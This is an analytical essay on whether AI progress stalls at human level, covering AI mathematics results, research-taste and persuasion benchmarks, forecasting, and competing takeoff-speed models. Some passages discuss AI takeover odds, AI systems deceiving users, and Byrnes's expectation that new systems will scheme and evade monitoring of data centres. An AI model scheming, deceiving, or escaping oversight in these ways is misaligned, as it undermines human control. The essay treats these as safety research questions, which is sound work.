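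Slower progress in open-ended work isn't enough to support the imitation view, which predicts that progress slows as AI nears human level. Suppose experts score 50 in both mathematics and business strategy, and AI gains 20 points a year in mathematics but only 5 in strategy. If it gains 5 points a year in strategy whether its score is 30, 50 or 70, then strategy is just harder for AI, and progress doesn't slow at human level. A single comparison with experts can't show whether the yearly gain falls as the score nears 50.

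### Mathematics

In mathematics, where software can check proofs, AI took 16 months to go from matching the best school students to proving results that every mathematician who tried had failed to prove.

| Date | Months since July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0 | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students |
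| May 2026 | 10 | An OpenAI model refutes Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 |
| September 2026 | 14 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems |
| October 2026 | 15 | OpenAI releases 372 results on open problems, then refutes the exponential time hypothesis |
| November 2026 | 16 | An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proves the Riemann hypothesis |

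In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared working with GPT-5 to working with a graduate student (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought GPT-5 could help a stuck researcher but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper.

The unit distance result, eight months later, was a very narrow win. Erdős had conjectured that among $n$ points in a plane, at most $n^{1+o(1)}$ pairs are exactly one unit apart, with the exponent approaching 1 as $n$ grows. According to *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026), the model found an arrangement with an exponent about $10^{-38}$ above 1. A human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

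The October results were on a larger scale and included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. On average, a result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

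According to the same post, the model had solved under 10% of the problems it tried. None of its results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. So AI had passed all humans on several hundred problems, but neither AI nor humans had solved several thousand others.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a result from later that month. The exponential time hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with $n$ variables, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

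$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, and here the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. The improvement doesn't carry over to other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Two human researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies precise limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.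 The proof took months of repeated guidance by an expert, unlike most of the October results, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. It therefore shows what a mathematician and an AI can do together, and the October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone.

These dates leave little room for a long stall at the level of professional mathematicians. But famous problems don't form a scale, and nobody can say how much harder the Riemann hypothesis was than the unit distance problem. One problem does come with numbers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ grids of numbers takes about $n^{\omega}$ steps, and researchers have tried since the 1960s to find the lowest possible $\omega$. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records up to August 2026:

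| Year | Best known exponent | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | People |
| 1990 | 2.376 | People |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | People |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Google DeepMind's AI |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's AI |

People lowered the exponent by less than 0.005 between 1990 and 2024. The first AI record lowered it by another 0.00016, and the second by 0.12, about 26 times as much as people had managed in those 34 years. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is the lowest possible value. Progress on this problem sped up just after AI passed the human record, then ended at the mathematical limit.

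A list of records has no entries for the years when AI was worse than people, so it can't be used to compare the rate of progress before and after AI reached human level. The two AI records also came from different companies' systems, so the jump between them doesn't measure how fast any one system improved.

Within mathematics, the October papers also let us compare a proof's correctness, which a computer can check, with its clarity, which people have to judge. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with many irrelevant citations, but she also thought the proof invented a completely new kind of code. The model found an idea new to a leading specialist but explained it worse than a competent student would. We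 would expect this if the training signal matters, although OpenAI may simply have put little effort into the writing.

### Choosing experiments

Researchers who train AI models use judgement to decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, but the resulting model gets a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI or human being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip for training AI, for up to 40 hours.

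The researchers recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score $s$, which was the lower of their two final scores:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach } s}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach } s}$$

If the expert took 40 hours and the model reached the expert's final score in 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and o1 had 0.07. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.84, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

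The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Progress sped up while models were still well below the experts, and it continued past the experts' level with no obvious change in pace. Final scores relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. So progress looks faster on the first measure and steady on the second.

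The record beyond human level is still short. A multiplier of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings above the experts, or less than four months of progress at the recent rate. "The best expert" here means the best of about three people on each task, none of whom could use AI to design experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models without a clear score. On four tasks, they told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and withheld the data for checking their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though neither fall was statistically significant. If the three-month doubling time also applies to these tasks, halving the multiplier is a small setback of about three months. The experts never tried the hidden-score version and might have done worse on it too.

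This experiment removed the score only while the models were working. They may still have learned to choose experiments by training on tasks with clear scores, so we can't tell from the result how good they would be if no such tasks existed.

Jaffe and Sherburn found other signs that optimising a score differs from doing research. Models rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was just luck, whereas the strongest experts measured at the start how much results varied by chance. An AI grader classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the human submissions either, so these tasks probably gave little reason to invent anything.

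### Persuasion and forecasting

Persuasion has no correct answers to check against, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points the AI moved it.

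| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters was nearly as large as the gap between those debaters and random members of the public. None of the 275 people outperformed it. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. AI has therefore far surpassed the best humans in a field judged by people.

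However, the AI led because it wrote more and faster, which favours the imitation view. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Both results fit the imitation view, since a good copy of the best human persuaders should roughly match them, and a much faster copy should beat them. But the tie comes from one experiment at one time, and we would need to repeat it with newer models to learn whether AI stays at that level or rises above it.

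Forecasts, by contrast, can be graded objectively but not quickly. A model that predicts next year's inflation has to wait a year for its grade. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a test made of questions about the future, reported that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first at the time.

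Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects to comparing current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term or generated by a program from databases, where AI has an advantage. The firm has a commercial interest in the answer, but the age of the human forecasts is a real weakness in the comparison.

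A plateau in forecasting is also hard to learn much from because some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price, which is already a good estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the test in August 2026 and found that 442 had done worse than the market price. None had clearly beaten it, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A Cassi AI system and the median superforecaster came closest.

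A system that copied the price would therefore do about as well as the best forecasters, human or machine. If AI scores level off there, we can't tell from these market scores whether the limit comes from copying or from how little anyone can know about the future beyond what the price reflects.

### Is there a growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also accept that AI will probably keep improving quickly.

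The best evidence for a chasm comes from the choice of research ideas, which can't be graded quickly and objectively. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the published literature in four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers that people published in 2026, defining human level as how closely those papers resembled one another. The proposals reached about 26% of human level for citing the same earlier work and 18% for having similar ideas.

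If quality is measured by resemblance to human work, a brilliant idea that nobody else had scores zero, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in likelihood of success. Proposals that no human paper resembled got the lowest ratings, so they were probably weak ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. The gap was smallest in presentation, which suggests that the bad writing in OpenAI's mathematics papers is not a general weakness of AI.

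Choosing a research idea and choosing an experiment are similar skills, so the difference between the two studies could come from the lack of a score, but it could also come from weaker models in IdeaTaste. Claude Opus 5.5 set the record on TasteVal, whereas several of the models in IdeaTaste were small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

IdeaTaste doesn't provide much evidence about the trend either. In one area, machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 5.95 for similar ideas, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 scored 2.32 with the same method. The human papers scored 13.56. Either AI's taste in ideas got worse while most of its other abilities improved, or the score depends on things other than ability. The second seems more likely, in which case a flat or falling score doesn't show that progress stalled near human level.

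There is some evidence that the chasm between fields with checkable answers and other fields is not growing. If a clear score were becoming more important, newer models should lose more when researchers hide it. On TasteVal, the older Opus 4.5 kept 40% of its multiplier without the score and the newer Opus 5.0 kept 49%, so the loss shrank, if anything, though two models and four tasks can't establish a trend. The persuasion results also show that some of AI's largest leads over people are on tasks without an answer key.

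A widening gap between fields with checkable answers and open-ended work wouldn't prove that progress on open-ended work slows near human level. If progress in mathematics speeds up while progress on open-ended work continues at its old rate, the gap grows every year even though neither slows down. Scores on the coding benchmark WeirdML fit this pattern, since they kept rising in a straight line while other measures sped up. METR's finding that none of the tests that models designed was useful is more worrying for AI's open-ended ability, because designing tests resembles a competent researcher's everyday work.

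### Other reasons why fields might differ

AI companies work harder on some fields than others, and a field in which they compete will move faster than one they neglect, even if its answers are no easier to check. They compete in mathematics. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, on the same day in November 2026. But companies probably chose mathematics partly because proofs are easy to grade and success is easy to advertise. If so, checkable answers speed up progress partly by attracting commercial effort, and adjusting for that effort would remove part of the effect we want to measure.

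Measurement also gets harder beyond expert level when people do the grading. Suppose judges can score business plans correctly up to 50, but rate any better plan as a 50. An AI that improves from 30 to 70 in steps of 10 gets ratings of 30, 40, 50, 50 and 50. The ratings stall at human level while the AI keeps improving. To tell the better plans apart, judges would have to wait and see which ones made money, and by then the AI that wrote them would be out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what people believed and gave after a conversation, instead of asking experts to rate the arguments.

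Judges can also make the opposite mistake and accept work that only looks good. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that several AI results had been retracted, none of which had a Lean certificate. Fields without a tool like Lean may contain similar mistakes that nobody has found.

Skills may also transfer between fields, which makes the original test less decisive. If a model learns to reason carefully on mathematics problems and uses the same habits to plan a business, it could pass human level smoothly in both fields. That would seem to support the arbitrary-point view, even though the model would have stalled in both without a checkable field to train on. The persuasive AI systems were general-purpose models prompted to provide information, and Jaffe and Sherburn think their trend may be a by-product of general improvement.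 Both results could therefore depend on training in other fields.

How far such skills transfer is still unclear. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis might not transfer much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The chess model C1's skill at individual chess problems didn't carry over even to whole games.

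## If progress slows at human level, what happens to takeoff speed?

By late 2026, no broad measure of AI ability had shown a lasting slowdown near human level, but progress could still slow if models run out of human expertise to learn from or turn out to lack some important ability. Some people who expect such a slowdown think AI would then pull ahead of people over several years, while others expect a lull and then a jump to superintelligence, perhaps achieved by a small team with ordinary hardware.

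### Three forecasts

In 2023, Cotton-Barratt forecast a fairly gradual takeoff. He expected language models near human level to take over expert advice, management and some software engineering. He thought research would be harder to automate, and so would what he calls executive capacity, the ability to decide how the world should be different and carry out a plan to change it. For a while, teams of people and AI systems would outperform AI systems working alone. He thought transformative growth could plausibly go on for several years before "truly wild things" happened.

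He expects progress to speed up later, though. One of his routes past human level is repeated amplification and distillation. He guessed that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might bring years or decades' worth of human progress in how to think. Getting the process to work well would be slow, but after that it could deliver centuries' worth of progress in a year.

Kosoy's imitation plateau would end when researchers found the missing ingredients of intelligence, and a fast takeoff might follow. She thought speeding up research with human-level imitations might still take years. A system with all the ingredients could improve much more suddenly, because it might need far less computing power to reach superintelligence.

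Steven Byrnes is the most pessimistic of the three about language models and expects the sharpest takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to start and build a billion-dollar company without human help, whatever training developers add. He expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's. He cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists and is fairly simple. The brain's design fits in a small genome, and people with that one design invented farming, science and computers.

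Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system of this kind. He thinks it might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years of work in six months. By his account, the same gap takes millions of person-years of research in the scenario *AI 2027*. The takeoff he describes would be sudden even if AI did none of the research.

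In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes regrets using the word "plateau". He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter more. Similarly, each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the last, but nobody expects it to take over the world. Rising scores on existing tests are therefore only weak evidence against his view, while an AI running a large company by itself would be much stronger evidence.

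If language models do need a successor, finding it could take a few years or several decades. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the wait depends on how much of a new paradigm AI needs, and lists the main discoveries behind today's models. The transformer dates from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022 and long chains of reasoning from 2024. If the missing idea is about as big as long chains of reasoning, developers might find it within a few years. But the list also has a 43-year gap between multi-layer neural networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010.

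### Would a new method leap across the human range?

The history of game programs is a reason to doubt Byrnes's leap. Chess programs took 49 years to improve from beginner level to the level of the best human, and Go programs took more than 30.

Byrnes reads the history of Go differently. In a discussion of his post, he compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. By this comparison, the old methods account for most of the 30 years. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose from about 2400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best.

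A critic replied that this comparison supports a more gradual takeoff than the one Byrnes expects. The critic argued that just as Go programs already played well before AlphaGo, language models would automate a large part of human work before the new method arrived. The new method would then need a year or two and enormous computing power to beat the best humans. AlphaGo itself was faster, beating the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, about five months later.

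The critic also estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training that a system needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. If effective compute grows 11 times a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that increase takes 17 to 29 months. But if Byrnes is right that a human-level system fits on one graphics card, its developers could rent 300 cards the same day. The estimate implies a slow transition to superhuman level only if the first versions of the new method are so inefficient that they already need most of the available hardware.

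The critic thinks someone would use a much cruder version of the method on a huge cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers would probably also combine the new method with language models, so its advantages would appear gradually.

Another commenter pointed out that evolution can only build on changes that are immediately useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that each help a little. If there are 20 such parts, an AI with five of them should already be somewhat capable. Byrnes answered that such an AI might still do only what language models can already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost finished. A third person compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through many working versions, but someone who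 copies its parts in a different order may have nothing that runs until the last one is in place.

Byrnes's answer is a better reason to expect that takeoff would surprise people than that the research would be short. A new kind of AI that learned like a six-year-old would look worthless to most people compared with a language model that proves theorems. Its developers could make clear progress for years while everyone else noticed it only when it was about to pass the best humans.

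Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the algorithm yet. He argues that valuable ideas can stay hidden for a long time, and points out that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A mathematician found a proof with Claude's help in November 2026. This doesn't undermine his general point, but it counts against his expectation that language models will help to find the new method only in the way search engines and software libraries help researchers now. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt, count against it more strongly. If language models can find new ideas in AI research as they have in mathematics, any stall will probably be shorter.

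### What if every step gets harder?

The fullest analysis of a milder slowdown is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson. It concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates progress by improving AI software while computing hardware grows slowly. Davidson says this starts when an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay that point. After that, he expects two problems with data to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

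One problem is the human-quality ceiling, the quality of the best training data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. A good undergraduate's worked solutions are below this ceiling, and a superintelligence's would be above it. So far, developers have raised the quality of their data towards the ceiling by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and having models rebuild software that people wrote. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as examples.

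Once AI matches the best human work, there is no better human work to collect. It then has to produce examples better than any it has seen, mainly by thinking for a long time, which uses scarce computing power. Davidson thinks AI can still progress past this point. An expert can already set a problem that no person can solve but that a program can check, and a model that solves it has produced data above human level.

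He calls the other problem the paradigm tax. Language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Models understand the transformer well because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written such material about it. AI could then match human researchers on the techniques it inherited but fall below them on the ones it invented.

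The AI could teach its invention to the next model by writing about it and adding that writing to the training data. If the next model learns as inefficiently as today's, a few papers would teach it little, so the AI would have to write something like a whole library, with many examples of the technique in different settings. Developers could also find ways for models to learn from less data, or avoid promising techniques that were too unfamiliar. All of these would slow progress somewhat.

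In Forethought's numerical example, AI without the handicap would take 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With the handicap, these steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. Each step takes 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first. Davidson would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

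### Is the handicap the same at every step?

Davidson's example assumes that each step suffers equally from the loss of human data. We can work out how much depends on this. Suppose that without any handicap, each step takes a fraction $q$ of the time of the step before, and that the handicap multiplies the length of step $n$ by $h_n$. Progress keeps accelerating as long as

$$\frac{h_{n+1}}{h_n} < \frac{1}{q}$$

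If each step would normally take half as long as the one before, progress will still accelerate as long as the handicap grows by less than a factor of two per step. Suppose four steps would normally take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the handicap multiplies them by 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1. They then take about 18, 13.5, 10 and 7.6 months. Each step is still shorter than the last, but the total is 49 months instead of 22.5, which is more than the doubling that would surprise Davidson.

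If each step would normally take 90% as long as the one before, a handicap that grew by only 12% per step would stop the acceleration. So Davidson's conclusion is fairly safe only if AI research would otherwise accelerate strongly.

The handicap may well grow. Human experts can help write tests and demonstrations at first, but Davidson expects these experts to become obsolete fairly deep into the explosion. Song and colleagues found that a more capable model's mistakes are harder for another model to spot, so each generation's work may be harder to check than the last generation's. In AI research, though, a developer can often train the next model and measure whether it is better.

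The handicap could also shrink. Davidson's summary describes the paradigm tax as a handicap that returns with every new paradigm, but later in the same article he says developers face it only once, because a learning method good enough to master one technique that nobody has written about should also work for the next. If only the first of the four steps took 50% longer, the total would be 28.5 months, and the last three steps would be as fast as they would be without the handicap.

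The ceiling on data quality might even make later progress faster than past trends suggest. Davidson considers the possibility that data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. Past trends would then already reflect the growing difficulty, which would level off once AI passed the ceiling. He leans instead towards the view that the difficulty arrives all at once, because extracting existing expertise seems different from creating new expertise.

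Developers already seem to feel some of the difficulty. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the head of a company that builds practice environments for AI developers says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world". (Red teamers are experts at attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Davidson himself points out that if progress hasn't slowed in areas where data is already close to the ceiling, the effect is probably small. AI progress has accelerated since 2024, which suggests the effect is small, although nobody has measured how close the data in each field is to the ceiling.

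Researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and have to keep updating it as the field changes. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter raised the more serious possibility that AI might be unable to do this if it learns much less efficiently than people. In that case, progress could not accelerate much until someone solved the problem, and the result would look more like Kosoy's plateau than like a series of steps that each take half as long again.

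### Is the missing data about human level at all?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, expects a lack of data to cause a much longer delay. In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026), he argues that AI can't get good at most things without practice and that AI companies don't have the data for this practice. More efficient learning doesn't help if the data doesn't exist. Simulations don't help much either, because an AI can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand.

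Reed gives the example of the chip manufacturer TSMC. He told Transformer that even if every employee wore a camera and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use this kind of data would take longer still. He thinks many such delays would add up to several years.

Davidson is much more optimistic about how quickly AI could learn ordinary jobs after a software intelligence explosion. He expects AI by then to learn at least as efficiently as people. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that in competitive industries it would learn to automate most work within a year. The main obstacle he sees is that companies may refuse to share their data.

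Davidson and Reed disagree partly because they consider different tasks. AI companies can observe AI research in their own offices and test new ideas there immediately, so AI can improve most easily at AI research. Getting data from a factory or a hospital is much harder. AI might therefore become far superhuman at designing AI while still learning to run a chip plant.

Reed's argument also has little to do with human level. Recordings of work at TSMC are equally scarce whether the AI that needs them matches an apprentice or the best engineer. If he is right, takeoff could take years even if the imitation view is completely wrong.

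### When ability arrives expensive

Toby Ord points out that when an AI needs to think for a long time to do a task, the ability is expensive to use at first, so it spreads gradually. Suppose the first AI that can do a leading scientist's work costs $5,000 for each hour of work it replaces, and this price falls tenfold every year. At first, companies would use it only for their most valuable problems. After a year, it would cost $500 an hour and compete with expensive consultants, and after two years it would cost $50 and compete with ordinary professionals. Most of the economic effect would therefore come some time after AI first reached the level of a leading scientist.

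This would also weaken the feedback loop in AI research. If a developer gets a new ability by training, every copy of the model has it from the first day. But if the ability requires hours of expensive computation for each answer, the developer may afford only a few hundred artificial researchers instead of a million.

Kosoy expected the first human-level imitations to be fast. Reasoning models make that less certain, since they can use a great deal of computing power on one problem. But distillation can reduce the computing power an ability needs, and AI companies would probably pay high prices for AI research, so the delay Ord describes may be shorter inside those companies than anywhere else.

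### Two delays of almost the same length

Suppose again that AI needs four steps to get from human level to far beyond it, and that without a slowdown they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The table shows when AI completes each step, in months after reaching human level, in three cases: no slowdown, a handicap that makes every step take 50% longer, and a 24-month stall after which each step takes half its normal time.

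| | No slowdown | Every step half as long again | Stall, then double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Step 2 | 18 | 27 | 33 |
| Step 3 | 21 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Step 4 | 22.5 | 33.75 | 35.25 |
| Time from step 1 to step 4 | 10.5 | 15.75 | 5.25 |

The handicap and the stall delay the final step by almost the same amount, but people get much more warning with the handicap. With the handicap, AI is clearly beyond human level for almost 16 months before the final step. After the stall, AI reaches the final step in just over five months.

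Suppose a government acts only after AI completes the first step, and then needs a year to pass a law and put it into force. With the handicap, the law takes effect in month 30, almost four months before the final step. Without any slowdown, it takes effect six weeks after the final step. After the stall, it is nearly seven months late, even though people had two extra years to prepare.

The stall is therefore safer than no slowdown only if people use the extra time. Transformer notes that people tend to worry less about AI if they think they have a couple of decades to solve its problems, and two years without progress could easily make them think that. Some investors and officials would probably conclude that AI had reached its limit.

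### What could people do with a pause?

During a pause near human level, researchers could study systems that were capable enough to be dangerous but that people still had a chance of controlling. They could find out when such systems deceive their users and test which methods prevent it. They could also have the systems do safety research, under supervision, or look for weaknesses in important software before a more capable AI could exploit them. Everyday use of human-level AI would also make it obvious to the public that AI was serious.

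People who work on AI safety disagree about how much this would help. In an online debate, one estimated that three years with AI near human level would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another thought such estimates were overconfident because they depended on many uncertain plans that might all fail for the same reasons.

Research during a pause will be most useful if the next AI systems resemble the ones studied. With Davidson's handicap, they probably would at first. If a new learning algorithm ended the pause, as Kosoy and Byrnes expect, methods for supervising language models might not work on the new systems. Byrnes expects these systems to be much more prone to scheming and deception. He also thinks tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train one, so a government that spent the pause learning to monitor a few giant data centres might be watching the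 wrong places.

Companies could also keep building hardware while AI progress stalled. If human-level AI were automating many jobs, it would bring in money, and companies would have good reason to keep buying chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year and spending by a factor of 2.5. If both trends continued through a two-year stall, developers would end it with 14 times their initial computing power. If spending stayed flat, they would have a little over twice as much as they started with.

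In a rough calculation, Davidson attributes about half of AI progress to research labour and the rest to computing power. On that assumption, 14 times as much computing power would by itself make progress about 3.7 times as fast (the square root of 14), so the doubled speed in the table is not extreme. Companies would also have had two years to use human-level AI for research. Large numbers of AIs doing research could test many variants of a new idea at once and quickly rewrite existing software to use it.

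Extra hardware could also make the end of a stall more gradual. With 14 times as much computing power, a developer could run an early version of the new method that would otherwise be far too inefficient to use. The stall would end sooner, and people would see a weak version of the new AI before they had to deal with a strong one. But if Byrnes is right that the method needs only one graphics card, there would already be enough chips to run an enormous number of copies when its first useful version arrived.

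## If human level is no obstacle, how fast is it left behind?

AI could pass human level without slowing down and still take many years to get far beyond it. Chess programs kept most of their pace after they overtook the best human, yet they needed 14 years to gain their next 650 rating points. How long AI takes depends on how wide the range of human ability is, how fast developers add computing power and better algorithms, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

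### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If 100 researchers improve a system by 10 points a year, 200 equally good researchers should improve it by 20. But if each point becomes twice as hard to gain, the 200 researchers will improve it by only 10.

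On the arbitrary-point view, recalcitrance doesn't suddenly rise at human level, but that alone is no reason to expect AI to pass that level quickly. Bostrom expected it to because he thought optimisation power would surge. Once a system can do most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If the system supplies all the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, its ability grows exponentially.

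Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Most recent forecasts are moderate by this standard, including many that other people would call fast.

### Continuous progress can be very fast

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would become superintelligent without a sudden jump. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody would build a slightly worse AI before anyone built a superintelligent one. That earlier AI would already transform the economy and give its owners almost as much military power as the superintelligent one.

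Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but his definition allows for very rapid change. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defines it as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double.

The essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated, has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The heading makes sense if weaker AI systems speed up the economy and research before superintelligence arrives, because the world then changes sooner than it would if little happened until one group made a breakthrough. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still very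 steep.

Christiano's argument is about the shape of the curve. To work out how long AI would take to get from an ordinary professional's level to the best human's, we also need to know how far apart those two levels are.

### How wide is the human range?

Effective compute is the natural unit of distance for predicting AI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) was an early attempt to use it. Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His central guess was that the second would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He gave a 25% chance that the transition would take less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years, and an 80% chance of less than ten.

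In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson notes that Bostrom's takeoff starts at human level, roughly where the takeoff in his own report ends. Davidson thought the stretch before human level mattered more to the disagreement about speed. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that stretch ended.

Davidson's forecast of when all this would happen is out of date. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the same model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

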